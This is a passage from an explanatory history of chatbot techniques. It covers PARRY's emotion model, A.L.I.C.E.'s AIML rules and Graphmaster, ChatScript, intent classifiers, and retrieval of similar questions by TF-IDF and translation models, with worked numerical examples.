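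The program then asks how the student can validly assume that the two signals leave the midpoint at the same time, when the student is still trying to establish what "the same time" means in two distant cities. The student answers that both signals leave from the same point. The program accepts this, explains that "same time" is unambiguous for events close together in space, and asks what the method assumes about the speed of the two signals. The student types that the speeds are equal, and the lesson ends.

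The student answers "yes" to several different questions, and the program responds differently each time because it keeps track of which question it has just asked. But it does not use everything the student has typed. It asks whether the signals will meet at the midpoint or leave from it, although the student has already said they leave St Louis in both directions. All the physics comes from Taylor, who had to foresee the likely proposals and write a path for each. Weizenbaum thought the program's relevant questions justified the word "understood", but they are at least as much evidence of how well Taylor understood his students.

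### PARRY and its moods

Colby wanted a working model of paranoia, and a psychiatric interview was a convenient way to test it. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971), in *Artificial Paranoia*, gave their program the life story of an imaginary patient. He is 28 and single, works in a post office and bets on horses. He once beat up a bookmaker who had not paid him, and later thought the bookmaker might get the Mafia to take revenge. He is eager to tell this story, but only to someone who seems safe. According to the theory behind the program, a paranoid person searches what other people say for threats and insults, finds some that nobody intended, and reacts with fear or anger.

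PARRY therefore checks each message for five things, in this order:

1. a suggestion that the patient is mentally ill;
2. a reference to the Mafia or to a related idea, such as killing;
3. a reference to a sensitive subject, such as sex, religion, family or the patient's looks;
4. a "flare", which is a subject that leads towards the Mafia;
5. a remark about how the doctor and the patient feel about each other, including apologies and threats.

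The matching is simple. *The Processes of the Model* (1973), a chapter Colby drafted for a book, explains that the program first looks for "you" together with a word from a list of abnormal conditions. Both "You need treatment" and "Do you think you might be paranoid?" match. For questions about the patient's life, the program looks for "you" or "your" together with a topic, so "you work" and "your occupation" lead to the same answer. This rule could answer "Where do your parents live" with the patient's own address, so Colby and his colleagues put "parents" ahead of "residence" in the list of topics. For remarks about feelings, the program drops most of the words and looks at the order of the rest, which lets it treat "You are afraid of me" and "I frighten you" as the same statement.

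If none of the five checks finds a match, PARRY tests its fear and anger levels before trying to answer. When fear is high, it responds to a question by asking why the doctor wants to know. When fear is extreme, it ends the interview. High anger produces a hostile remark. The program searches its stock of personal facts for an answer only if both levels are fairly low.

Most of PARRY's replies are complete sentences that Colby's team wrote in advance and stored in lists. A later draft, *The Central Processes of the Model* (1974), describes how the program chooses among them. For a question about a sensitive subject, the level of mistrust determines whether the reply comes from the "hostile", "defensive", "personal" or "guarded" list. The program prints the next sentence on the list and deletes it so that it cannot appear twice. When a list is empty, PARRY asks to change the subject, and when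 it runs out of ways to ask, it ends the conversation.

### One insult in numbers

Fear, anger and mistrust each have a level between 0 and 20. A provocation raises fear or anger by a fraction of the distance that remains to the top:

new level = old level + fraction × (20 − old level)

An insult therefore has a larger effect on a calm PARRY than on one that is already angry. Mistrust rises whenever fear or anger does, by half the same fraction of its own remaining distance. (The printed formula for mistrust has the whole variable where it must mean the fraction, because otherwise the level would shoot far past 20.)

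In the 1973 draft, the fraction is 0.3 when the doctor suggests mental illness in a question and 0.5 when the suggestion is a flat statement. The draft describes these fractions as shares of the current level, but anger could then never rise from 0, so it makes more sense to use them in the 1971 formula.

Suppose anger and mistrust both start at 0 and the doctor types "You are delusional". The first check finds "you" and a word on the list. Because this is a statement, anger rises by 0.5 × 20, to 10, and mistrust by 0.25 × 20, to 5. The program replies with the next sentence from its "alienated" list, such as "I think I know what you doctors are up to". If the doctor had asked "Do you think you might be paranoid?", anger would have risen only to 6 and mistrust to 3. Fear also rises in the 1971 version, which would push mistrust up further, but there is no published fraction for it.

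After each exchange, the program lowers anger by 1, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by 0.05. If the doctor follows up at once with "You need treatment", anger rises from 9 to 14.5, a smaller jump than the first. If the doctor says only harmless things instead, anger is back at 0 after ten subtractions, but mistrust is still 4.5. Mistrust also has a floor that rises with each provocation, in this case from 0 to 1, which it would take 80 subtractions to reach. If the doctor provokes PARRY early, mistrust will probably stay raised until the interview ends.

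An interview printed by Colby and colleagues shows the effect. PARRY's fear is already so high that it refuses to discuss the Mafia. When the doctor suggests that it may be paranoid, it replies "You want to keep me in the hospital". When the doctor remarks that mentally ill people belong in hospital, PARRY predicts electric shocks. The doctor types "No we will not do that", and PARRY replies "Bye" and shuts down. The doctor's last message is not threatening, so the reply makes sense only because the program still has the high levels that the two earlier messages produced.

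### Mistakes that fit the character

Most of PARRY's matching is as shallow as ELIZA's, but its paranoid character makes many of the failures look natural. Colby and colleagues noted that a paranoid person tends to react to a word like "police" and ignore its context, as a program that relies on keywords does. A man obsessed with one story can also return to it at any moment. When PARRY cannot interpret a message and has been discussing a flare, it prints the next statement on that subject or moves to a topic one step closer to the Mafia.

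In one interview, PARRY has just told the story of the bookmaker when the doctor asks, "And did he get even with you?" The program cannot interpret the question, so it moves to "gangsters", which comes after "bookies" in its chain of subjects, and replies "No one has any power over gangsters". The same sentence appears in another chapter draft, *Validation* (1974), as the reply to a psychiatrist who had asked whether the patient was actively trying to avoid the underworld. The psychiatrist, who had been expecting to interview hospital patients, called the reply a non-sequitur and suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. Colby, however, wrote in *The Central Processes of the Model* that when PARRY jumps back to an old subject in this way, its apparent rigidity is "a function of linguistic non-comprehension" and has nothing to do with the simulated paranoia.

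DOCTOR's role gave it a similar excuse, but a therapist can leave most of the talking to the patient. PARRY had to answer questions about itself, so it needed a biography, and its suspicious character covered the gaps. The cover was not complete. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, reported that three clinicians who interviewed early versions had diagnosed brain damage. The team traced this to irrelevant replies caused by poor matching. A psychiatrist could put evasion down to paranoia, but simple inattention suggested a different illness. (The formal tests on psychiatrists come later, with the question of why people believe the replies.)

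The second version of PARRY made its failures to understand the doctor part of the simulated patient's reasoning. *The Interaction of Inferences, Affects, and Intentions, in a Model of Paranoia* (Faught, Colby and Parkison, 1974) prints the program's rules in full. Under one rule, if PARRY fails to understand too many of the doctor's messages, it takes this as evidence that the doctor is not rational. Under another, if the doctor is both irrational and hostile, it concludes that the doctor is crazy. When a doctor complained "You didn't answer my question", PARRY replied "Maybe it wasn't worth answering".

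### What state bought and what it cost

The second PARRY was much better at following a conversation. After each reply, it listed short questions the doctor might ask next, with the full meaning of each. If PARRY had just mentioned the hospital where it was staying, "Where?" would mean "Where is the hospital" and "How long?" would mean "How long have you been in the hospital". It could also work out whom a pronoun referred to. When asked "Did he get even with you?", a question the first version could not handle, it took "he" to mean the bookmaker and replied that the bookmaker was behind the gangsters who were out to get PARRY.

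Researchers had to write the 1974 program's beliefs, rules and intentions themselves. It had about 50 beliefs that could change during an interview, such as "doctor wants to help Parry", each with a score from 0 to 10 for the evidence behind it. About 150 inference rules changed those scores, and 12 intentions, from telling its story to leaving, competed to determine the next reply. All of this simulated one imaginary man in one kind of interview. Faught and colleagues wrote that much of their effort had gone into deciding which beliefs, feelings and intentions people bring to an interview, separately from programming the mechanism. Colby and his co-workers had estimated in 1971 that a complex simulation might need thousands of hours of coding and debugging before it was plausible enough to test.

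More hours of work would not have closed every gap. Colby's team tried to include with each belief whatever a reasonable interviewer might ask about it, but he admitted in *The Central Processes of the Model* that "one cannot anticipate everything". If PARRY has told the doctor that the Mafia know about it and the doctor asks where, the program has no place stored. It detects that the subject is the same and prints the next line of its story, "They know who I am". A stateless program needs a reply for each kind of message, but once the right reply also depends on the subject, the previous question and the mood, the author has to consider combinations of them. The ball script avoided most of this work only because arithmetic, unlike a patient's life story, follows general rules.

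When a program keeps state, a misreading can also distort its later replies. Late in the interview that Faught and colleagues printed, the doctor, who had been helpful and had even apologised once, typed "I find you interesting". PARRY classified this as a mild insult and recorded that the doctor was hostile, dishonest and unfriendly. This may have been a good simulation of paranoia or a poor match, and it is hard to tell which because PARRY was meant to be paranoid. ELIZA would have started again with the next message, but PARRY kept those conclusions and added others when the doctor called it "very sick". When the doctor later typed "I really like you", it replied "Never mind. I've got it all figured out."

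## Rule bases with tens of thousands of hand-written replies

Colby's team put much effort into what PARRY kept in memory between messages. A.L.I.C.E., which first ran in 1995, keeps very little and relies instead on having a large number of replies. Its creator, the computer scientist Richard Wallace, explains in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.* that, in his experience, most casual conversation is "stateless", meaning that a suitable reply depends only on the latest message. If so, a program for small talk would hardly need a memory, but it would need a reply to nearly everything people commonly type.

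A.L.I.C.E. had about 41,000 rules when Wallace described it, compared with roughly 200 in ELIZA by his count. More than 500 volunteers contributed to the project. The program won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most human-seeming chatbot, in 2000, 2001 and 2004.

### What one rule looks like

The volunteers wrote in AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language), a format that resembles the code of a web page. Its basic unit is the category, which pairs one input pattern with one reply template. McNeal and Newyear, in *Basic Components of AIML*, a guide for librarians, begin with a question about opening hours, for which a category could look like this:

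```
<category>
<pattern>WHEN DO YOU OPEN</pattern>
<template>The library opens at nine on weekdays.</template>
</category>
```

Before matching, the program strips the punctuation from the user's message, capitalizes it and expands contractions. The pattern must then match every remaining word, so WHEN DO YOU OPEN matches "When do you open?" but not "When do you open on Sunday?"

To allow for extra words, an author can use the wildcard `*`, which stands for one or more words. ELIZA's 0 could also stand for none, whereas with `*` the author needs a separate pattern for that case. The template can copy the words the wildcard matched. *Beyond AIML* (Wilcox, 2008) gives the example of the pattern `MY NAME IS *`, which produces the reply "It's good to meet you" followed by the name. If a user types "My name is Bob, because I was named after my father", the reply includes the whole explanation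 as part of the name.

### Searching the tree

A.L.I.C.E. has a component called the Graphmaster that stores its 41,000 patterns as a tree. Each branch is a word, so all patterns beginning with "who is" share their first two branches. A.L.I.C.E. can therefore match a message without comparing it with every pattern in turn. Wallace compares the tree to folders on a computer, where the words of a pattern are nested folders and the template is a file in the last one.

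The program follows the user's message down the tree word by word. At each point it tries the branches in a fixed order:

1. the wildcard `_`, which stands for one or more words, just as `*` does;
2. the exact next word of the message;
3. the wildcard `*`.

If a branch doesn't lead to a match, the program goes back and tries the next one, stopping at the first complete match. Suppose the tree contains `WHO IS RICHARD WALLACE`, `WHO IS * WALLACE` and `WHO IS *`. "Who is Richard Wallace?" matches the first pattern exactly. "Who is Docter Wallace?" matches the second, because the misspelt title has no branch of its own, so `*` matches it and the search continues to "Wallace". "Who is Socrates?" matches the third.

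In ELIZA, an important keyword could have a high rank wherever it stood in the sentence. AIML has no ranks and instead chooses a reply by the positions of words and wildcards, read from left to right.

### A memory of one sentence

A category can also include a "that" tag, which holds a pattern for the program's previous sentence, and a "topic" tag, which holds one for the current subject. For example, if the program asks "Do you like movies?" and the user answers "yes", a category with the pattern `YES` and the "that" pattern `DO YOU LIKE MOVIES` supplies the reply "What is your favorite movie?"

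The Graphmaster treats the context as a continuation of the message, so the path through its tree runs through the user's words, then the program's last sentence and finally the topic, with `*` filled in wherever the author has specified nothing. Context therefore only decides between categories that have the same input pattern. Wallace prints a set of categories for knock-knock jokes in which the program asks "Who is there?", then repeats whatever the user replies and adds "who?" This fails for "Banana" if any of the 500 volunteers has written a category for the single word `BANANA`, because the exact word takes priority over the wildcard at the first branch, before the program has checked its own last sentence.

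A.L.I.C.E. made almost no use of topics. Bruce Wilcox, a games programmer, later built a rival system with the writer Sue Wilcox. In *Suzette, the Most Human Computer* (2011), they reported that only 55 of the 41,000 rules in A.L.I.C.E.'s 2005 version belonged to a topic. A topic usually consisted of one rule that matched any message and asked another question from a list. A user who mentioned being an accountant would be asked about clients, professional associations and liability, whatever they answered, and seemed to have no way to change the subject.

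They also reject Wallace's view that most chat is stateless. They point out that a program that has learned the user is ten years old should not later ask what he does for a living. People who talk to A.L.I.C.E. must do without context, so its logs are weak evidence of how people talk when the other party can remember.

### "Tell me what Linux is"

Users can ask what Linux is in many ways, and AIML's `srai` tag saves developers from writing out the answer for each one. A category with this tag turns the message into a new one and sends it back to the top of the tree, as if the user had typed it, instead of printing its template. Developers never agreed on what the letters stand for, but candidates include "symbolic reduction" and "synonym resolution".

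Wallace's example is a category with the pattern `DO YOU KNOW WHO * IS`, which rewrites the message as `WHO IS *`. With a rule of the same form for "tell me what", a message might go through this chain:

1. The user types "Yes, please tell me what Linux is." The pattern `YES *` splits it into "yes" and the rest, and the program looks for a reply to each part.
2. A second rule removes "please", leaving `TELL ME WHAT LINUX IS`.
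3. The pattern `TELL ME WHAT * IS` catches "Linux" and produces `WHAT IS LINUX`.
4. The category for `WHAT IS LINUX` contains an answer that somebody wrote, and the program prints it after its reply to "yes".

A user who types only "Tell me what Linux is" enters the chain at the third step. The rules for "yes", "please" and "tell me" also work for questions about Socrates or potatoes, so an author who adds a new subject has to write a rule only for the plainest form of the question.

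The same tag handles synonyms ("howdy" becomes "hello") and common mistakes ("your a" becomes "you are a", with a remark about the spelling). It also makes facts easier to update. McNeal and Newyear suggest storing a library's fines under an invented pattern, `LIB2FINES`, and redirecting every wording of the question to it, so that the librarian only has to edit one template if the fines change.

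By 2009 A.L.I.C.E. had around 20,000 of these rewriting categories, according to *Safe Reductions and Dangerous ones* (2009), a blog post apparently by its developers. They extracted the rewrites into a separate program, the Summarizer, which applies as many as it can and prints the result. It shortened "In fact he has gone to another country" to "He went abroad", and "You can rest assured what he says is absolutely correct" to "He is correct".

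### Writing replies to what people have already typed

Wallace observes that people are notoriously bad at guessing what users will ask, so he preferred to work backwards from the logs, a method he called targeting. The program records each message that matched only through a wildcard, along with the category it matched. Software then proposes a more specific pattern by adding the next word of the message to the old pattern. If "I need help installing Linux" had matched `I NEED HELP *`, for instance, the software would propose `I NEED HELP INSTALLING *`. The botmaster, who is in charge of the chatbot, writes a reply for each proposed pattern, skips it or deletes it, starting with the most common messages.

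A person makes every decision because Wallace did not trust the public to teach the program directly. Many users deliberately fed it false information.

He argues for targeting on the grounds that a few messages are extremely common and most are rare. Their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Someone who writes replies to the 10,000 likeliest messages can therefore accomplish far more than someone who writes replies to 10,000 made-up ones.

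A small calculation shows how much more. Wallace gives the shape of the curve but not the counts, so suppose that users type a million different messages in all and that each rule answers exactly one of them. The share of traffic covered by the *k* commonest messages is then

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000).

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for 100 million different messages.

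| Rules written | Coverage, 1 million messages | Gain from the last 1,000 rules | Coverage, 100 million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.0% | 52.0 points | 39.4% |
| 2,000 | 56.8% | 4.8 points | 43.0% |
| 5,000 | 63.2% | 1.6 points | 47.9% |
| 10,000 | 68.0% | 0.7 points | 51.5% |
| 41,000 | 77.8% | 0.2 points | 58.9% |

Wallace is clearly right about which rules to write first. The first thousand cover more than half the traffic, whereas a thousand picked at random from the million would cover about 0.1% on average. But on the same curve, later rules add very little coverage each. In the one-million case, each doubling of the rule base adds just under five percentage points. Wilcox and Wilcox put A.L.I.C.E. at 120,000 rules in 2011, and by this calculation the extra 79,000 rules would have raised coverage from 78% to 85%.

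The real program appears to have done much better. *CAN YOU SPEAK ABOUT* (Stern, 2005) describes a list of A.L.I.C.E.'s 10,000 most common inputs, drawn from ten years of logs, which its developers were selling for $999. Wallace commented under the post that only 2–5% of messages, depending on the chatbot, match only the last-resort pattern, a lone `*`, which would mean coverage of 95–98%.

Rewrites account for part of the difference, since they let one reply serve many wordings. But Wallace's figure also includes every message that matched a broad wildcard, even if the reply didn't help the user. For example, A.L.I.C.E. responds to `I NEED HELP *` with "Can you ask for help in the form of a question?", which Wallace notes suits both "I need help installing Linux" and "I need help with my marriage".

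Wallace also argued that people say surprisingly few different things. About 2,000 words accounted for 95% of the first words that users typed, and each first word had, on average, just under two possible second words. This average understates the variety in users' messages because it gives a rare first word with one possible second word the same weight as "I" or "you", which can be followed by many words and begin a large share of messages.

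One chatbot's logs may be of limited use to another. For example, "Who is Dr Richard Wallace" was among A.L.I.C.E.'s most frequent inputs, but few customers will ask a shop's chatbot that. Stern expected a chatbot with a narrower subject or deeper conversation to get many messages that were not on the list. Wallace agreed that the distribution depends on the chatbot, but said that thousands of inputs are common to all chatbots, partly because customers go off topic to try to break the program. Even a shop's own logs measure only how often people ask something, so a serious message, such as a report that a kettle gives electric shocks, may rank far below "hello".

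### When rules get in each other's way

A new category can change the replies to messages that used to work, and an existing category can block a new one. McNeal and Newyear illustrate the second problem with a library that does not lend ebooks and tells people so in a category with the pattern `_ EBOOKS *`. The library then adds a more helpful reply, under `* GOOGLE EBOOKS *`, for people who want to read their Google ebooks on its computers. The program never gives the new reply because it tries `_` before anything else, so "Can I access my google ebooks at the library?" still gets "We do not currently offer ebooks."

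Changing the underscore to an asterisk fixes the problem, because the search then reaches the word "google" before "ebooks" and takes the more specific path. Both versions still fail on "What is the average price of ebooks on websites?", replying that the library does not offer any.

A match can also keep the program from reaching a usable reply. In Wilcox's example, one category rewrites questions about wanting movies, and another, `DO YOU WANT *`, has a usable reply. (His first pattern, as printed, would not match his test sentence, but `DO YOU WANT * MOVIES` would.) The program takes the first category, rewrites "Do you want to go to the movies" as "want movies", and may then find nothing specific for the new message. It does not return to the second category, so in A.L.I.C.E. the user would get one of the stock remarks attached to the lone `*`. AIML also could not restrict a wildcard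 to numbers, so the pattern `* PLUS *`, meant for arithmetic, would match "my sister plus her husband" too.

Rewrites can even trap the program in an endless loop. In A.L.I.C.E., `WHO IS * WALLACE` rewrites the message as `WHO IS RICHARD WALLACE`, on the reasonable assumption that users are misspelling his name rather than asking about the Scottish rebel William Wallace. When the developers moved the rewrites into the Summarizer, they left behind the category that answered `WHO IS RICHARD WALLACE`. The rewritten question then matched `WHO IS * WALLACE` again, and the program kept rewriting it as itself. The rule had worked for years only because that category answered the rewritten question, but nothing in the rule showed that it depended on the category.

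No general method can determine whether any given set of rewrites will loop, so the developers settled for a stricter test that is easy to apply. They classed a rewrite as safe if it always makes the message shorter, since a message cannot keep losing words forever. Rewriting `I AM REALLY *` as `I AM *` passes. Rewriting `I LOVE *` as `I LIKE *` fails because the length stays the same, although it is harmless by itself. Wallace's own correction of "your a" to "you are a" also fails, because it adds a word. The test lets people share rewrites without reading all of them, but it rejects many good ones.

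### Fewer rules that match more

Wilcox came to AIML while building characters for an online world set on Mars, and found the language "woefully inadequate". His main complaint was the number of categories needed for one idea. Because `*` cannot match zero words, reacting to "mother" anywhere in a sentence takes four patterns: the word alone, at the end, at the start and in the middle. Matching "I", "love" and "you" in that order, with or without other words before, between or after them, takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns, because a wildcard may be present or absent in each of four places.

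AIML also had no way to refer to a class of words, such as names or adverbs. A.L.I.C.E. had separate categories to turn "I am Jack", "I am Jake", "I am James" and "I am Jane" into "call me" plus the name, and about a thousand patterns to remove adverbs from the beginning of a sentence. Wilcox estimated that, without this waste, the 40,000 rules would shrink to fewer than 5,000, but he was promoting his own language and did not show how he got the figure. The file of rewrites he examined held 9,000 patterns. The developers later counted 20,000 rewriting categories, which suggests that a large part of the rule base had no reply of its own, but neither number is large enough to explain a reduction to 5,000.

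His alternative became ChatScript, which Wilcox and Wilcox released as open source. It differs from AIML in several ways.

- A pattern lists the words that matter and ignores the rest of the sentence, so one rule replaces the sixteen.
- A word in its basic form matches all its other forms. "Like" also covers "liked".
- A concept is a named set of words. After an author defines `~meat` as bacon, ham, beef and chicken, the single pattern `(do you like ~meat)` covers all four. ChatScript comes with about 1,300 ready-made concepts.
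- Each rule applies to questions, to statements or to both. AIML discards the question mark and has to infer the difference from the word order.
- Every rule belongs to a topic with its own keywords, and the program tries the current topic first.
- Follow-up replies stand directly under the line they follow, where AIML repeats that line in a separate "that" pattern which fails if it contains a typing error.

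By default, the program also stops using a rule once that rule has produced a reply, so it does not tell the same user the same thing twice. Wilcox and Wilcox say they matched input more precisely with less than a tenth as many rules as A.L.I.C.E. AIML later adopted one of these ideas, sets of words, in Wallace's *AIML 2.0 Working Draft* (2014).

Shorter patterns are more likely to match inputs they weren't meant for. Wilcox's sample rule for "Do you love this movie?" also matches "Do you love Sigourney Weaver in this movie?", which he decided was not worth preventing. No pattern language can stop an author from writing a wrong reply, either. His sample topic on the film *Aliens* names Ridley Scott as the director instead of James Cameron. Scott directed *Alien*, the first film in the series.

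### Intents and example phrases

In the 2010s, products such as Google's Dialogflow and IBM's Watson Assistant let companies connect many wordings to one reply without writing patterns. The developer lists intents, which are things a user may want, such as returning an item or tracking an order, and writes some example phrases and a reply for each. A classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples, then matches each user's message to an intent.

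Suppose the shop has three intents: "return an item", "lost receipt" and "track an order". When the message about the kettle arrives, the classifier gives each intent a score. A common method converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, using the formula

share of an intent = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all intents.

If "lost receipt" scores 2.0, "return an item" 1.9 and "track an order" 0.1, the shares are 49%, 44% and 7%. The program prints the reply for "lost receipt" and leaves out the 30-day limit, as the version with question-answer pairs did.

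The gain over patterns is real. The rule-based version of the shop's chatbot recognised "send it back" and failed on "return it", while a classifier with a few examples of each will probably also recognise "take it back to the store". The replies are still fixed, so the shop can have a lawyer read all of them. (A close relative of this design skips the training and searches a store of questions and answers directly.)

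A classifier gives the developer no single rule to inspect, because each decision depends on all the example phrases together. In AIML, the botmaster can find the exact pattern that caught a message, even if it takes some time. If the developer adds "I lost my receipt, can I return this?" to the examples for "return an item" and retrains the classifier, the top two scores for the kettle message might change places, and so might those for messages nobody was thinking about. The library had much the same trouble with its ebooks, but it could fix the problem by correcting an underscore. Careful teams keep a list of test messages with the right intent for each and run it after every change.

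As with a similarity search, there is always a top-scoring intent, even for a question about the weather, so the chatbot needs a minimum score below which it gives a fallback reply. Developers target fixes in almost the same way, by reading the logs for messages that went to the wrong intent and adding them to the examples for the right one.

### The work of keeping it consistent

When a shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, someone has to find every reply that mentions the old period. This is easy if all wordings of the question lead to a single template, as with McNeal and Newyear's library fines. If several authors have typed the period into replies about receipts, sales and Christmas presents, the chatbot will still give the old period in some answers until someone has corrected them all.

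It is hard to see which AIML categories are connected. Wilcox complained that a category with `srai` gives no visual clue to where its message will end up, and that the common habit of sorting patterns into files by their first letter makes this worse. Sorting this way puts the rule for `TELL ME WHAT * IS` and the answer it leads to in different files.

A chatbot with a personality also has to be consistent about itself. Wilcox and Wilcox first wrote their character Suzette as an artificial being living on Mars, then made her a student in Hawaii with a French background. As they added topics, from burial customs to genetically modified organisms, she became too knowledgeable for an ordinary student, so they rewrote her past to include a long series of degree courses and oddly talented parents. Users asked about things that were not in her life story, and each new answer had to agree with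 the earlier ones. The couple write that they "spent ages weeding out inconsistent replies", dead ends in the story and lines that sounded like them instead of her. The film topic alone had about 200 rules. *MAKING IT REAL*, a later paper by Wilcox and Wilcox on their chatbots, argues that a first-rate chatbot should tell its life story and have a consistent personality, which takes "a lot of script".

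Their client, the company behind the Mars world, spent a quarter of a million dollars on the technology. In the summer of 2009 it suspended the work indefinitely because it was short of money, had no users yet and did not know what it wanted the chatbots to do.

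## Finding the stored answer to a similar question

Volunteers wrote A.L.I.C.E.'s replies specifically for it, but many of the questions that customers and beginners ask already have a written answer on a help page or in a list of frequently asked questions (an FAQ). A program can use these question-answer pairs unchanged by finding the stored question most similar to the user's and printing its answer. Nobody has to write patterns or sort example phrases into intents, and the owner can cover a new subject just by adding another pair. However, the program needs a way to measure how similar two questions are, and people can ask the same thing in entirely different words.

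### FAQ Finder

One early system of this kind, FAQ Finder, took its answers from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. Many groups kept a file of common questions with agreed answers so that newcomers would not ask them repeatedly. In 1997, Burke, Hammond and colleagues described a version with 187 of these files in *Natural Language Processing in the FAQ Finder System*. They had in mind someone with a single question about table saws who did not want to read dozens of messages a day about woodworking.

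The user typed a question in ordinary English. A standard search engine compared it with whole files and listed the likeliest ones, and the user chose a file. FAQ Finder then scored every pair in that file and showed the best five. Each score was a weighted average of three numbers:

- **Word statistics.** The program compared the user's words with those of the stored question and its answer, and gave rare words more weight.
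- **Related words.** WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, connects both "ex-husband" and "ex-wife" to "ex-spouse". Words one link apart scored 0.32 and words two links apart 0.24. The program took the best score for each of the user's words and averaged them.
- **Matched words.** This was the share of the user's words that had any match at all in the stored question.

WordNet helped match a question about an ex-husband's debts to one in the file about an ex-spouse's debts. It could not match "How do I reboot my system?" to "What do I do when my computer crashes?", because that requires knowledge of computers rather than word meanings. Burke and colleagues decided against adding such knowledge because they would have needed it for every subject on Usenet.

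They also tried analyzing grammar, with little success. Their parser classed "How often should I change the oil on a shovelhead Harley?" as a question about time, but put "What is the proper oil change interval for a shovelhead Harley?" in a different class. Another tool did not recognize the word "reboot", so it parsed "faster" in "How do I reboot faster?" as a noun, presumably meaning a person who fasts.

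To test FAQ Finder, the team took 241 questions that people at the University of Chicago had typed into it and searched the files by hand for answers. They found answers to 138. For these questions, they measured how often the right answer was among the five that the system displayed.

| Method | Right answer found |
|---|---|
| All three scores | 67% |
| Word statistics alone | 58% |
| WordNet alone | 55% |
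| Pairs picked at random from the file | 39% |
| Matched words alone | 36% |

The combination beat both of its main parts, so word statistics and WordNet must have failed on partly different questions. But 67% is less impressive next to the 39% that the program could have got by luck, and users also had to pick the right file first. (It was among the top five files 88% of the time.)

The other 103 questions had no answer in the files. FAQ Finder had a minimum score for returning an answer, but Burke and colleagues found that at any setting that kept most of the right answers, the program "confidently returns garbage in most cases". Matching with WordNet alone was better at rejecting these questions than the full system, but it found fewer right answers.

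### Scoring one question by hand

FAQ Finder's word statistics use a formula called TF-IDF, which is still a common starting point for text search. The weight of a word in a stored pair is

weight = *n* × log(*M* ÷ *m*),

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs in the pair, *M* is the number of pairs in the file and *m* is the number of pairs that contain the word. A word that occurs in every pair gets a weight of 0. The program gives the user's words weights in the same way and compares the two lists by their cosine:

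cosine = sum of the products of the weights of shared words ÷ (length of list 1 × length of list 2).

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The cosine is 1 if the two lists have the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no word in common. BM25, a widely used method related to TF-IDF, adds less to the score for each further repetition of a word and adjusts for the length of the text.

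Suppose the shop has 100 stored questions and a customer types "Can I send my kettle back?" The program ignores very common words such as "can", "I" and "my". "Send" occurs in 20 stored questions, so its weight is log(100 ÷ 20) = 1.61, using natural logarithms. "Back" occurs in 5 and gets 3.00, and "kettle" occurs in 2 and gets 3.91. The length of the customer's list is √(1.61² + 3.00² + 3.91²) = 5.18.

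One stored question is "How do I clean a kettle?" Its words are "clean", with a weight of 3.22, and "kettle", so its length is 5.07. The two questions share only "kettle", so the cosine is 3.91² ÷ (5.18 × 5.07) = 0.58. The table gives the scores for this question and two others.

| Stored question | Words and weights | Shared word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I clean a kettle? | clean 3.22, kettle 3.91 | kettle | 0.58 |
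| Do you send orders abroad? | send 1.61, order 1.61, abroad 3.91 | send | 0.11 |
| How do I return an item? | return 2.30, item 1.39 | none | 0 |

The customer wants to return a kettle and gets instructions for cleaning it. The only stored question with the right meaning shares no words with the customer's, so it ties for last. Weighting words by rarity usually helps, but here it gives the most weight to "kettle", which matters least because the shop's return policy is the same for all items.

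This calculation uses only the stored questions, whereas FAQ Finder would also have counted the words in the answers. Suppose the answer about returns is "Just send it back to us" and the one about cleaning is "Boil it with vinegar, then rinse." If we keep the old weights and give "boil", "vinegar" and "rinse" 4.61 each because they appear in only one question-answer pair, the return question's score rises from 0 to 0.51 and the cleaning question's drops to 0.31. The customer now gets the right reply, but only because the person who wrote it happened to use the customer's words. If the answer had been "Bring it to the store", the return question would still score 0.

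### Learning which words go together

WordNet's editors recorded related words by hand and left out most technical terms and names. Statistical methods can find such relations automatically, given enough pairs of questions that mean the same thing but use different words. In the early 2000s, no large collection of such pairs existed. In *Finding Similar Questions in Large Question and Answer Archives*, Jeon, Croft and Lee (2005) found a way to build one from Naver, a Korean website where people posted more than 25,000 questions a day for others to answer.

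Many users did not check whether somebody had already asked their question, so the archive was full of duplicates in different wording. Jeon and colleagues assumed that if two answers are very similar, their questions probably mean the same. They took 68,000 pairs from a section for computer novices and used each answer as a search query against all the others. If answer A found answer B at rank *r*₁, and B found A at rank *r*₂, the similarity of the two was

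½ × (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂).

They kept every pair of questions whose answers scored above 0.005. This threshold was lenient, since two answers could pass if each came just above 200th in the other's ranking. It produced 331,965 pairs, one of which matched "I'd like to insert music into PowerPoint" with "How can I link sounds in PowerPoint?"

The team then treated each pair of questions as a sentence and its translation, and applied a method that IBM researchers had developed for machine translation. The method starts with random probabilities that one word translates into another. For each word in one question, it divides a count of one among the words in the paired question according to the current probabilities. It adds up these counts over all pairs to calculate new probabilities, and repeats the process until the probabilities settle. "Music" and "sound" appear on opposite sides of many pairs,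 so they get a high translation probability. For "bmp", an image format, the most probable translations after "bmp" itself were "jpg" and "gif".

To rank the stored questions, the program estimates how likely each of them is to "produce" the user's question. For one word *w* of the user's question, the probability is

P(*w*) = (1 − λ) × Σ T(*w*|*t*) × (share of *t* in the stored question) + λ × (share of *w* in the whole store),

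where the sum runs over the words *t* of the stored question and T(*w*|*t*) is the learned probability that *t* translates into *w*. The last term keeps P(*w*) from being 0 when nothing matches. The program multiplies these probabilities for all the user's words.

In the kettle example, suppose the program has learned to translate "return" into "send" with a probability of 0.1, "return" into "back" with 0.1, and "item" into "kettle" with 0.01. Let λ be 0.2, and suppose the store contains 500 words, excluding very common ones, and 20 of them are "send". "Return" makes up half of the stored question it appears in, so the probability of "send" is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.048. Jeon and colleagues gave every word a probability of 1 of translating into itself. They could not justify this in theory, but it worked better.

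| Customer's word | From "How do I return an item?" | From "How do I clean a kettle?" |
|---|---|---|
| send | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| kettle | 0.0048 | 0.4008 |
| back | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| Product | 0.0000097 | 0.0000064 |

The right question now ranks first by a small margin. One strong match is no longer enough, because each stored question is scored against all of the customer's words.

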